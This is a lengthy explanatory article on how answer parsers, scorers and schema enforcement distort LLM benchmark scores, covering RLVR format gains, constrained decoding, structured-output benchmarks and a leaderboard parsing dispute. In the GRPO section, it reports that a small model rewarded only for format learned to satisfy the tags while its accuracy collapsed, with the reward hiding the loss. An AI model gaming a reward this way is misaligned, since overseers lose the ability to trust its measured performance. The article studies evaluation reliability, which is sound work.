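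Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, avoided the problem of mixed set-ups by generating answers from released models before and after RLVR, then scoring the same answers with several parsers. One question from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, asks for a runner's average speed. Before RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B ends its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After RLVR, it puts the letter B in a box. Both answers are correct, but a parser that accepts only boxed answers credits only the second.

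Over 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the parsers disagreed even on whether the trained model was better:

| Where the parser looks | Gain from training in points |
|---|---|
| Only in a box | +30.6 |
| In a box or a plainly stated answer (Lyu's parser) | +9.8 |
| In a box, then for a letter in the text | +1.0 |
| Only on a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Lyu's own parser was too strict here and missed some of the untrained model's answers, mostly options written out on their own line. Even 9.8 points therefore overstates the improvement. The last parser looks for a line that neither of Lyu's prompts requests.

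Parsers copied from public code measured an average gain of 22.5 points across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests, compared with 4.0 for Lyu's. Format therefore accounted for 82% of the 22.5-point gain. When language models read a sample of the replies instead, format's share was 77%.

These percentages don't apply to published results, because Lyu used some of the parsers on tests they weren't written for. They also depend on the models. On GSM8K and MATH-500, both the trained and untrained models already boxed nearly every answer, so box-reading parsers showed almost no format gain. For a 32-billion-parameter model that already boxed its answers on request, the format share was 2% (confidence interval −19% to 20%).

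### Up 66 points or down three

CRISP shortens a model's reasoning by instructing one copy of the model to be concise and training a second copy, which doesn't get the instruction, to imitate the first. The method uses no reference answers, so there is no obvious reason it would make a model better at mathematics. On MATH-500, it cut a typical Qwen3-8B reply from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050.

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a post by the developers of CRISP, compares three scorers on the same replies, eight to each of the 500 problems. The prompt specifies a last line that begins "Answer:".

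| Scorer | Where it looks | How it compares | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | After "Answer:" in the last 300 characters | As text, after some tidying | 18.55% | 84.97% |
| B | As A, then in a box | As text, after some tidying | 78.15% | 85.70% |
| C | In a box, or a plain number or sum | By mathematical equality | 96.35% | 93.00% |

After training, Qwen3-8B's score is 66 points higher with scorer A and 3 points lower with scorer C. Before training, the model usually put its answer in a box, as it had learned to do in its original training, and often left out the line the prompt required, so scorer A missed most of its correct answers. Also checking the box recovers 59.6 points, and comparing answers by mathematical equality recovers another 18.2, because it accepts 0.5 for 1/2 and 2√2 for √8.

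CRISP changed both habits. When Qwen3 writes concisely, it drops typesetting commands before it drops content, and the second copy learned that style. It wrote the "Answer:" line and used plain notation such as 1/2, which scorer A could match. Almost all of the gain that scorer A measured came from this change in style.

Scorer C had the opposite problem. It is Math-Verify with its default settings, which recognises only numbers and arithmetic expressions outside a box. Many of the trained model's replies had an "Answer:" line and no box. Scorer C gave no credit for correct answers on that line if they were names, compass directions or option letters.

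A fourth scorer, D, runs scorer C and then runs it again on whatever follows "Answer:", as if that text were in a box. A reply passes if either attempt succeeds. After training, scorer D accepts 129 more of the 4,000 replies than scorer C, which brings the score to about 96.2%. Before training, it adds at most 0.7 points to scorer C's 96.35%. By this measure, CRISP lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. For Qwen3-14B, scorer C shows a fall from 94.53% to 91.00%, but scorer D adds 5.5 points to the score after training, which turns the loss into a gain of one or two points.

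Scorer D gives the most plausible results of the four, but it is generous. It would pass a reply with the right answer in the box and a wrong one on the last line. Testing for mathematical equality can also give too much credit. In one of the post's examples, x² − 2x + 1 gets credit where the reference is (x − 1)². If the problem asked for a factorisation, that reply would only repeat the expression given.

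Parser errors may explain only part of the low scores. In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues reported an earlier test of Qwen3-4B without its long reasoning mode. The model scored 81.0% on MATH-500 when the prompt asked for a boxed answer and 39.1% when it asked for an "Answer:" line. Across three benchmarks, the parser missed a correct boxed answer in only 18.1% of replies. They concluded that the unfamiliar instruction also made the model reason worse. Some of that apparent harm may have come from comparing answers as text, which the later post found lowered scores.

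### Rewarding the form alone

A small experiment in 2026 tested what happens when a model is rewarded only for format. The researcher used GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that compares each reply's reward with the average for the same problem, to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems, then tested it on 50 others. The prompt asked the model to put its final answer between two tags. Each run used a single random seed, so the results illustrate what can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

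In the table, format is the share of replies that used the tags, and accuracy is the share whose last number matched the reference.

| What earned the reward | Format before | Format after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 | 1.000 | 0.228 | 0.025 |
| The right number, found by a lenient parser | 0.390 | 0.062 | 0.258 | 0.335 |
| Both, weighted 30% format and 70% accuracy | 0.390 | 0.838 | 0.258 | 0.325 |

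With the format-only reward, the model learned to use the tags every time and almost stopped solving the problems. Most of the fall in accuracy had happened by step 20 of 100, when accuracy was down to 0.060 and the format score had reached 0.968. A wrong number between the tags received the same reward as a right one, so the model had no incentive to work the problem out. Someone watching only the reward would have seen it reach its maximum and missed the fall in accuracy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that what researchers can observe during RLVR is in general not enough to detect wrong answers that the scorer accepts. The paper's remedy is to check separately whether some of the answers are right.

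The researcher who ran the GRPO experiment also audited three parsers on 500 replies, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to identify the final answer in each. In a separate check of 50 replies, the model's labels matched the researcher's on 48, and the researcher had mislabeled the other two. Based on the answers the model identified, 140 of the 500 replies (28%) were right. Precision is the share of credited replies that were right, and recall is the share of right replies that the parser credited.

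| Parser | Precision | Recall | False positives | Right answers missed | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: right number anywhere | 0.703 | 0.964 | 57 | 5 | 38.4% |
| Last number in the reply | 0.962 | 0.914 | 5 | 12 | 26.6% |
| Strict: number between the tags | 0.957 | 0.314 | 2 | 96 | 9.2% |

The lenient parser gave credit for numbers in the model's working. The strict parser missed more than two thirds of the correct answers because the untrained model often left out the tags. The last-number parser came closest to the true accuracy of 28%.

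The most faithful parser may not make the best reward, however. The researcher trained the model once with each parser and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the results on 50 problems. The untrained model and the one trained with the lenient parser both scored 0.460. Training with the strict parser gave 0.480, and training with the last-number parser gave 0.320. The gap between 0.460 and 0.320 is seven problems out of 50, which could easily be chance. When the model sampled its replies at random instead of always choosing the most likely next token, the last-number parser came second and the strict parser last. The experiment does not show which parser to train with.

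The run with the strict reward also produced a format gain. The strict parser's score rose from 0.100 to 0.270, and use of the tags rose from 0.417 to 0.890. The last-number parser's score rose only from 0.265 to 0.282, so about nine tenths of the apparent gain came from greater use of the tags.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) provides better evidence on strict rewards. It trained Qwen3-4B with twelve seeds and found that replacing the default scorer with a strict one as the reward changed accuracy by 0.8 points (95% confidence interval: −1.9 to 3.6), so strictness did no clear harm. Two of the twelve runs with the default reward drifted into a form of answer that the strict scorer mostly rejected, but no run with the strict reward did.

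### A withdrawn gain in Greek

A trained model can also score better under a parser because it writes less. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models from three companies on worked examples to make them reason in Greek. Their prompts asked for a line with "The answer is" followed by a letter, but their scorer searched the whole reply and took the last option mentioned.

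Suppose B is right and a model writes, "The answer is B. A is too heavy, C is too short and D would melt." The scorer records D and marks the reply wrong. A model that stops after the first sentence is marked right. This rule penalised models that explained their answers, and it gave the fine-tuned model an advantage of 29.8 points on one set of questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos believed the result and wrote it up, then withdrew it after finding the fault. The advantage disappeared when the scorer read the requested line first.

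The false gain was 18 standard errors from zero, so a significance test would not have exposed the biased scorer.

Fine-tuning also lowered one Qwen model's score on Greek mathematics, but most of the loss seems to have been in format rather than in knowledge. Accuracy fell from 92.9% to 83.3%, while the share of replies without the requested line rose from 3.3% to 18.2%. Among replies that included the line, accuracy was 96.0% before fine-tuning and 95.8% after. That comparison could overstate the fine-tuned model's accuracy if the model tended to leave out the line on harder problems.

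The researchers found another fault when they checked their scorer for use as a reward. Greek uses a decimal comma, but the scorer deleted commas, so it turned 3,5 (three and a half) into 35. This could have led it to credit wrong answers, but in practice they found only five affected answers, all correct ones marked wrong.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos then used RLVR to repair the format, and set the rules for judging the result before training began. The share of replies without the requested line fell from 24.1% to 2.5%. In a control run with random rewards it was still 22.1%, so the improvement came from the reward, not from extra training alone. Accuracy rose from 73.7% to 77.2%, but they do not claim a gain in reasoning, because changing only the random seed had moved an earlier model's score by 7.7 points.

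## 2025 to 2026: valid structured output with wrong or empty values

The Greek models learned through training to write the line their scorer required. Developers can also enforce a format while a model is writing, and they often want to, because another program will read the answer. They ask for structured output, which is an answer in JSON that fits a schema. A schema lists the fields an answer must have and the type of value that belongs in each. This constructed one is for invoices:

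```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["supplier", "date", "total"],
  "properties": {
    "supplier": {"type": "string"},
    "date": {"type": "string"},
    "total": {"type": "number"}
  }
}
```

The schema requires the answer to include a supplier and a date as text and a total as a number, but it does not specify the correct values.

### Blocking tokens that would break the schema

A language model writes one token at a time, picking each from a list of possible tokens with probabilities. Constrained decoding changes that list. At every step, a program works out which tokens could still lead to an answer that fits the schema and blocks all the others. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

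p′(token) = p(token) / P(allowed)

Here P(allowed) is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of data extraction from PDFs, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer a mode that works this way.

Suppose an invoice is missing the page with the total. The model has written `"total":`, and its next token would be a quotation mark, to begin "not stated", with probability 0.90, the digit 4 with probability 0.06, or the digit 1 with probability 0.03. The schema requires a number, so the program blocks the quotation mark. Dividing the remaining probabilities by P(allowed), which is 0.09, raises the digit 4 to 0.67 and the digit 1 to 0.33. The model will now write a number, perhaps the invoice number, although it was ten times as likely to write "not stated".

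*Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), a later study of constrained decoding, credits Reddy and colleagues with the result that the distortion depends on P(allowed). At each step, the distortion, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (how far one set of probabilities is from another), equals log₂(1/P(allowed)). That is about 3.5 bits in the invoice example, but only 0.01 bits if the model gives 99% of its probability to allowed tokens. A schema that also permits `null`, JSON's empty value, at least gives the model a valid way to omit the total.

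Constrained decoding is meant to make every finished answer valid, but it can fail because an answer may hit its length limit before the last bracket, and each provider supports only part of the schema language. In *ExtractBench*, the Claude models gave 12 to 15 valid extractions out of 35 when the schema was in the prompt, but only 5 when the provider enforced it.

Even when enforcement works, it can make the values worse. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 200 requests to schedule a meeting. The model had to return a calendar entry with a date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. Every answer fitted the schema, whether the prompt merely asked for JSON or the decoder enforced it. But enforcement reduced the share of entries with every detail right from 91.5% to 48.0%. All 104 faulty entries under enforcement had the wrong duration. One listed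 a 30-minute meeting as 180 minutes, and a calendar program would have booked it.

Ray suggests that small models need room to write out their working, which a rigid schema doesn't allow. This explanation fits the arithmetic problems in the same study, where accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3%. It fits the calendar case less well, because the model only had to copy the duration from the request.

### Six checks on one invoice

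The earlier Halden Paper invoice, now with a date, reads "Halden Paper, invoice 4471, 3 March 2026, total due 1,250 euros". A scorer can apply six checks, from loosest to strictest. Each wrong answer in this table passes the check beside it and all the earlier ones, but fails the next.

| Check | Wrong answer that passes |
|---|---|
| It parses as JSON | `{}` |
| The required fields exist | `{"supplier": 4471, "date": null, "total": "n/a"}` |
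| The types fit | `{"supplier": "", "date": "", "total": 0}` |
| The fields are non-empty | `{"supplier": "TODO", "date": "TODO", "total": 1}` |
| No field holds a placeholder | `{"supplier": "Nordic Office Supply", "date": "2026-03-13", "total": 1520}` |
| The values match the source | none, if the comparison is sound |

The empty object in the first row passed all 890 tasks of FieldWorkArena. The answer in the fifth row is the most dangerous because it looks like a real invoice.

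A program can run the first five checks without the invoice, so they are easy to run but can't detect a wrong total. Schemas can be stricter than the one above, with a minimum length for text, a range for numbers or a list of permitted values. These rules catch impossible values, such as when one model in *WORTH Benchmark* picked sentence 207 as a clue in a story with 134 sentences. A range limit would reject 207 but still accept any wrong sentence number from 1 to 134.

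The check for empty fields can also reject correct answers. *VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,777 US government forms, instructs models to return `null` when a form lacks the requested information. The scorer therefore needs the form or a reference answer to determine whether an empty field is correct.

### What a list of placeholders misses

A placeholder filter usually compares each value with a list of banned strings, as in this constructed example:

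```python
BANNED = {"todo", "tbd", "n/a", "[city]"}

def no_placeholder(value):
    return value.strip().lower() not in BANNED
```

The function rejects "TODO" and "[city]" but accepts "unknown" and "not specified". Adding "unknown" to the list of banned words would reject some correct answers, for example when investigators never found the cause of an accident. Searching for banned words inside longer text would catch "TODO: add supplier", but it would also reject a supplier called Todo Papel.

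Text copied from the prompt passes too. If the schema describes a field as "name of the company that issued the invoice" and the model returns that description, the value passes because it is non-empty text that isn't on the list. Barzelay and colleagues found a related fault, which they call schema echo, in several small models. The models returned the schema's structure instead of the form's values, which lowered their scores by 45 to 65 points. No list could contain every plausible invented value, such as "Nordic Office Supply".

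A filter works better when its list comes from the prompt. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, used 31 short prompts such as "Name a city" and requested the answer in several formats. One version told the models to put the answer in square brackets, "like [answer]", and some replies just repeated the template's filler word or the name of the category.

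Such echoes would have distorted Parikh's results. The study measures how varied the models' answers are by giving each answer a higher score the less often other models give it, so the word "answer" in place of a city would have scored as highly original. Parikh's guard treats a reply as a failed attempt if it contains nothing but the category word or the template's filler. Without the guard, square brackets seemed to raise the average score by 0.16 bits per model, compared with 0.13 bits with it.

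The effect was small. The guard suits one-word answers to a known template, but it doesn't check whether an answer is right, so "banana" would pass as a city. It can also reject a legitimate answer, since one prompt was "Pick a word" and a model could reasonably pick "word".

Searching the invoice for each value would catch "Nordic Office Supply", which doesn't appear there. But the search would accept 4471 as the total, because that number is on the invoice, and reject the correct date, "2026-03-03", because the invoice spells out the month. To catch both wrong values, a scorer has to compare each field with its own reference value.

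### Twenty-one models, scored value by value

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 21 models. Each task has a source, a question and a schema. The sources are Wikipedia passages (5,000 tasks), PDF documents such as old scans and dense tables (209 tasks), and recorded meetings (115 tasks). The models receive every source as text, including transcripts prepared in advance for the "image" and "audio" tasks, so the scores don't depend on how well a model processes pictures or sound.

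One question is whether the film directors Hal Ashby and Ciro Ippolito have the same nationality. The model must return a list of the directors and their nationalities, a true-or-false verdict and its reasoning.

The scorer first checks whether the answer parses and fits the schema. The share of answers that do is the JSON pass rate, and an answer that fails also gets zero for its content. The scorer then splits the answer into single values, each with its position in the structure, and compares them with the reference:

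value accuracy = reference values matched exactly / all reference values

In an example from Singh and colleagues, the reference has the name "Hal Ashby", the nationality "American" and the value `false` for whether he is alive. If a model returns "United States" as the nationality and matches the other two values, its output is structurally valid, but its value accuracy is 2/3.

The table shows the model with the highest value accuracy for each kind of source, in percent.

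| Source | Best model | JSON pass rate | Value accuracy | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2 | 83.0 | 52.6 |
| Images | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5 | 67.2 | 11.3 |
| Audio | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0 | 23.7 | at most 0.9 |

On text, 18 of the 21 models had a pass rate above 95%, while their value accuracy ranged from 75% to 83%. The widest gaps were on the meetings, whose transcripts are about eight times as long as the Wikipedia passages. Qwen3-30B passed the schema check on 99.1% of the meeting tasks but got only 19.7% of the values right.

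The two measures rank the models very differently. On text, GLM-4.7 ranks first for value accuracy but sixteenth for pass rate, while Schematron-8B ranks nineteenth for value accuracy but third for pass rate. Schematron-8B's pass rate is 1.8 points higher than GLM-4.7's, but its value accuracy is 7.6 points lower. The rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.08, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

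Some mismatches are not real errors, though. The scorer rejected "First of December" where the reference was "December 1st", and an ISBN without the prefix "ISBN:". It also gives no credit for correct list items in the wrong order. Singh and colleagues therefore report a second measure that gives partial credit for shared words. On that measure the three models in the table score 88.4%, 83.7% and 46.4%, so differences in wording may explain much of the gap on images.

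Partial credit, by contrast, can reward wrong answers. In one meeting, the target market was people aged "15 to 35 years" and a model returned "25 to 35". This wrong answer scored 0.57 out of 1 because it shared "to" and "35" with the correct one. It is hard to determine the share of correct values from either measure, but for the meetings it is clearly far below the pass rate.

Singh and colleagues also tested three models on the meeting tasks with the provider enforcing the schema. Invalid answers score zero, so dividing value accuracy by the pass rate gives the accuracy among valid answers, shown in the last column.

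| Model | JSON pass rate | Value accuracy | Accuracy within valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0 → 95.6 | 23.7 → 27.0 | 27.6 → 28.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 77.3 → 86.9 | 19.0 → 21.2 | 24.6 → 24.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9 → 80.8 | 18.0 → 17.3 | 20.7 → 21.4 |

Enforcement changed how many answers were valid, and for GPT-5.4 it lowered the number. The values in the valid answers were about as accurate as before. These models didn't show the loss that Ray found in much smaller ones, although 115 tasks are too few to rule out a modest effect.

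The researchers turned off the models' reasoning wherever the provider allowed it, to match how companies usually run extraction. The same models might do better with reasoning on, and the test did not include the newest models of late 2026.

### The gap depends on the task

Valid answers can be almost entirely right when a document states each value plainly. On the government forms in *VAREX*, where the values appear in labelled boxes, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.0% of fields exactly right from page images. Small models did much worse, largely because they didn't follow the instructions. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL scored 9.7%, while a version fine-tuned for extraction scored 90.8%.

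The gap between valid formatting and correct values is wide when the model has to work the values out. In *OpenExempt*, Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on US bankruptcy law, where the model must decide which of a debtor's possessions the law protects from creditors. Only 0.75% of the structured responses were malformed, and the scorer counted those as wrong. Yet no model exceeded an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.63 on any of the advanced tasks. GPT-5 returned only two malformed responses in the whole test, so perfect formatting could hardly have raised its score of 0.40 on the hardest task, which asks for the best overall way to protect the debtor's property.

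Ordinary extraction can also go wrong often, even when the output fits the schema. For *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset for training models to fill in schemas, annotators reviewed 100 answers drafted by another model, all of which fitted their schemas by construction. The annotators edited 77 of the answers and changed 272 of the 858 values (31.7%).

### Accident reports: three measures, three winners

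Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues separate form from content in more detail in *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026). They gave 300 accident narratives from the US National Transportation Safety Board to SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model. It had to return a JSON record for each narrative, with eight lists for categories such as phase of flight, hazard and consequence. The record also had to include quotations as evidence and links showing which concept led to which.

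To recover a JSON object, the parser removes any formatting marks around the answer and tries to decode the rest. If that fails, it tries the text between the first opening brace and the last closing one. A record is fully compliant only if it also has the right report number, all the required lists and properly formed links. To judge the content, reviewers with aviation expertise matched the model's concepts with a reference list of 3,763, accepting different wordings of the same idea.

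The researchers tried four prompts: one without examples, one with a single worked example, one with four fixed examples, and one with the four examples most similar to the narrative. All figures are percentages.

| Examples in the prompt | Object recovered | Fully compliant | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 9.7 | 14.8 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| One | 85.3 | 53.3 | 51.5 | 21.9 | 30.8 |
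| Four fixed | 90.7 | 42.7 | 55.2 | 22.1 | 31.5 |
| Four similar | 89.3 | 33.3 | 55.7 | 22.7 | 32.3 |

A different prompt scored best on each measure. Four fixed examples gave the most recoverable objects, one example gave the most compliant records, and four similar examples gave the highest F1. The F1 lead over four fixed examples is uncertain, at 0.75 points (95% confidence interval −0.92 to 2.40). The fall in compliance between the same two prompts is better established, at 9.3 points (1.3 to 17.0). Someone who chose a prompt by its parse rate would have seen a figure near 90% and missed that the model found fewer than a quarter of the concepts.

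The required lists may be empty, so a record with the right report number and no concepts would also comply. Without examples, 29 records passed every structural check, but none of the 300 responses contained a usable quotation.

The links had the opposite problem, with 40.8% of the 1,804 that the model produced across the four prompts malformed. In 349 cases the model wrote the label `RESULT_IN` instead of `RESULTS_IN`. Nanyonga and colleagues counted these as errors rather than correcting them.

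The larger model, Qwen3-8B, was tested on 35 of the narratives and returned a recoverable object all 140 times. Its F1 was highest, at 51.4%, with one example in the prompt, but its compliance was highest with four similar examples.

### Why validity needs its own score

Scoring only the content would also be a mistake. A payment program that expects a number in the field `total` will stop with an error if it receives a sentence, even a correct one. Ray describes structured output as a contract between programs, in which agents pass JSON to tools and other software checks the fields before acting on them. On the Structured Output Benchmark, GPT-OSS-20B returned unparseable JSON for 659 of the 5,000 text tasks, or about one in eight.

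Answers that don't parse and answers with wrong values also need different remedies. A program can detect a parsing failure immediately and either ask the model again or pass the case to a person, but parsing doesn't reveal a wrong total in a valid record. Ray points out that retrying helps with invalid JSON but doesn't correct valid answers that are wrong.

Enforcing a schema can make more correct answers usable. In Ray's true-or-false logic problems, the small models often put the correct value in a malformed object. Enforcing the schema raised the share of answers that were both valid and correct from 27.2% to 33.3%.

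### Reporting both measures

Ray recommends reporting validity, accuracy and the rate of valid but wrong answers separately, and *LLMStructBench* (2026) also separates a document's validity from the accuracy of its values. Ray's main experiment shows why one score is not enough. Three small models each answered 1,000 problems, once with JSON requested in the prompt and once with the schema enforced. Each column gives percentages of all 3,000 answers.

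| | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5 | 100.0 |
| Right, in any form | 19.7 | 11.0 |
| Valid and right | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5 | 88.9 |

Enforcement raised the share of valid answers by 38.5 points but lowered the share of right answers, counted in any form, by 8.7 points. A program that can use only valid answers would have received about the same share of right ones either way (12.0% and 11.0%), but far more wrong ones with enforcement. The last row also shows how much a scorer that checks only the format would over-credit the answers.

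For records with several fields, evaluators should also report how many records are right in full, because small error rates add up. If a form has 11 fields and each is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, only 80% of forms will be free of errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on *VAREX* are close to this, with 98.0% of fields and 82.8% of forms right. On the text tasks of the Structured Output Benchmark, 99.97% of GPT-5.4's answers fitted the schema, 82.5% of the values were right, and 48.6% of the answers were right in full. A company that pays invoices automatically needs to know the share of answers that are right in full, while the share of correct values may be enough for one that only wants to make its archive searchable.

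## 2024 to 2026: strict parsing and the correct answers it rejects

A stricter parser reduces over-credit, but it also rejects correct answers that appear outside the requested place. Suppose 120 of 200 replies are correct, for a true score of 60%. A lenient parser accepts all 120, plus 20 wrong replies that contain the right number by accident, so it reports 70%, which is 10 points too high. A strict parser rejects those 20, but it also rejects 30 correct replies that lack the requested closing line, so it reports 45%, which is 15 points too low.

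Evaluators disagree about whether those 30 answers deserve credit. Some consider following the requested format part of the task, while others think a mathematics test should measure mathematics, so a correct answer should count even if it appears in the wrong place. The best-documented dispute over this took place on a public leaderboard.

### The required closing sentence

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which compared thousands of them on the same tests. One test, MATH-Hard, used 1,324 of the hardest problems in MATH. The prompt began with five solved examples, each ending in a set sentence borrowed from an earlier paper on Minerva, a mathematics model. The parser looked for that sentence:

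`Final Answer: The final answer is(.*?). I hope it is correct.`

The part in brackets captures whatever the model writes between the two fixed phrases. A model that boxed the right answer and stopped there received no credit.

In September 2024 the user SandInTheDunes pointed out, in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, that the base model and its instruction-tuned version had very different mathematics scores. Someone on Reddit had looked at the raw answers and found correct results that the leaderboard had counted as invalid. The maintainers confirmed the cause but defended the rule, writing that quality models should be able to follow the format of the examples and that the leaderboard penalised those that didn't. SandInTheDunes replied that the model had given a good answer and "that's what counts for real world users." The maintainers answered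 that users also need models to follow a format, for instance when they want data written like an example. They added that the rule exposed models that had overfitted to one format.

A second user raised the same complaint in October. Replying to ChuckMcSneed in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, the maintainers said MATH-Hard tests both mathematics and learning from examples in the prompt. They thought models such as Qwen2.5 had lost the ability to learn from examples through heavy instruction tuning. But they said they were considering a looser format that would focus on mathematics.

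Their defence has some merit, because copying a format from examples is a real skill and some models had evidently lost it. But a single score can't separate that skill from mathematical ability. Someone who saw a low MATH-Hard score would conclude that the model was bad at algebra, when it may only have ended its replies with a different sentence from the one in the examples.

The maintainers had already changed some scores without running any model again. MaziyarPanahi, in *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*, noticed that the leaderboard gave this model 0.31 on MATH-Hard while the published file of individual answers implied a much lower score. The maintainers explained that Meta had helped them find a parsing fault, and that they had redone the extraction from the existing answers and recalculated the average. They had forgotten to update the files of individual answers,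 which still held the old verdicts and made the new score look wrong.

### Three places to lose a right answer

In February 2025, Hugging Face stopped using the old scorer. Its *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists examples of answers that the old code misread at each of its three steps. This table shows one example from each step.

| Step | Text | Old scorer | Math-Verify |
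|---|---|---|---|
| Find the answer | Concluding he has `\boxed{5}` cars | found nothing | 5 |
| Convert it to mathematics | The final answer is `2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0`. I hope it is correct. | 0 | the whole equation |
| Compare it with the reference | 1/3 against 0.333333 | different | equal |

The maintainers' defence applies only to the first row. In the second, the model wrote the required sentence, but the scorer still misread its answer. In the third, the scorer didn't recognise a rounded decimal, which is unrelated to the format. The strict rule about the closing sentence had hidden ordinary bugs because any low score could be blamed on the model's failure to follow it.

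The equation in the second row shows how a partial parse can also produce over-credit. The old code apparently kept only the right-hand side, 0. If the same code read the reference answer, which is also the equation of a plane, it would reduce that to 0 too, along with any other equation ending in "= 0", such as x + y + z − 5 = 0. A wrong plane would then match the right one, much as two missing answers matched in the older MATH code. Even if the code read the reference correctly, an equation cut down to 0 would match on any question whose answer is 0. Hugging Face lists only lost answers and doesn't mention whether false matches occurred.

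The new parser may have a similar fault. In one row of the published table, Math-Verify parses the model's answer, `\boxed{41}`, as 4. This is either a misprint or another partial parse, and a partial parse would earn credit wherever the reference answer was 4.

### A new order for 3,751 models

Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted. On average, each was credited with solving 61 more problems, which raised its score by 4.66 points. The gains were largest in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), where answers are often sets or matrices. In extreme cases, a model gained nearly 90 points on one of these subjects.

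The size of the change varied widely between models. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. DeepSeek models almost tripled theirs, because they usually put answers in a box, where the old code couldn't find them. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the MATH-Hard ranking, and almost all the models just below them were derived from Qwen. On the overall leaderboard, which averages several tests, the first four places stayed the same, but many models further down rose by 200 places or more.

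Hugging Face reports no hand check of the newly credited answers, so the 4.66 points measure only the change in score, not how many of those answers were correct. Some of the new credit may be undeserved, because Math-Verify can accept an unfactorised expression when the question asks for a factorisation. But a few such errors are unlikely to explain why scores doubled for Qwen and tripled for DeepSeek, since both families were known to write answers in a form the old parser couldn't read.

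### What people read in 1,000 replies

Comparing two parsers can't show which is right, so somebody has to read the replies. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had four people read 1,000 replies to multiple-choice questions and note which option, if any, each reply chose. The readers didn't see the correct answers. The replies came from eight small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) and four kinds of prompt.

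The researchers then compared three kinds of automatic method with the human readings. The first was a list of 18 text patterns, such as "Answer: A" and "correct answer is A". The second took the most probable option letter. The third was xFinder, a language model fine-tuned to extract answers, which they tested in two sizes. The table shows each method's agreement with the human readings, measured by Cohen's kappa.

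| Method | No format requested | Reasoning, then a fixed form | Fixed form only | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Letter probabilities | 0.75 | not applicable | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| xFinder, larger | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| xFinder, smaller | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| People with each other | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Patterns and xFinder do almost equally well when models answer in a fixed form, and both do worse when models reason first. But the patterns, like the letter probabilities, tend to underestimate the models, while xFinder tends to overestimate them. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions, Llama-3.2-1B scored 38.8% with the patterns and 44.9% with xFinder when it reasoned first.

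xFinder's main error is to name an option when people found no valid answer. The readers found none in 58 of the 1,000 replies, most often because the reply contradicted itself. Molfese and colleagues then built 1,000 replies whose reasoning supports one option and whose last line names another. The larger xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them as having no valid answer. It flagged 10.9% of another 1,000 replies that argued for several options.

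Like the model graders that compare their own solution with the reference, xFinder sometimes solves the question itself. When given a text that listed all the options and stated that one was correct without saying which, the larger version named a letter 58.9% of the time on MMLU-Redux, and 68.2% of those letters were right. A program that returned this text for every question would therefore score about 40%, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

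These opposite errors matter when someone decides whether to let a model reason before it answers. The table averages the eight models' published scores on MMLU-Redux.

| Scoring method | Fixed form only | Reasoning, then a fixed form | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 57.7% | 57.6% | −0.1 |
| xFinder | 57.9% | 60.3% | +2.4 |

Someone who used only the patterns would conclude that reasoning doesn't help, because the patterns lose about as many right answers as the reasoning adds. But part of xFinder's 2.4 points may be over-credit, because people found no valid answer in 11.6% of the replies with reasoning, compared with 2.0% of those in the fixed form.

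The paper's central trade-off is that a tight format makes answers easy to extract but can make them worse. When scored with xFinder, models that answered freely beat those confined to a fixed format by 1.7 points across all subjects and by 2.5 points in science and mathematics. In the humanities the two did about equally well, probably because those questions depend more on recall than on reasoning.

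### When the lost answers change the finding

Under-credit distorts comparisons mainly when strict parsing rejects a larger share of correct answers from some models than from others. Three studies from 2026 show the effects of this unevenness.

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) studied whether a model sticks to a wrong answer that appears earlier in the conversation, even after it receives evidence. In a small preliminary test, the strict parser counted 154 of 400 answers as correct when the conversation contained no wrong answer, and none of 400 when it contained one. The wrong answer seemed to have lowered accuracy by 38.5 percentage points.

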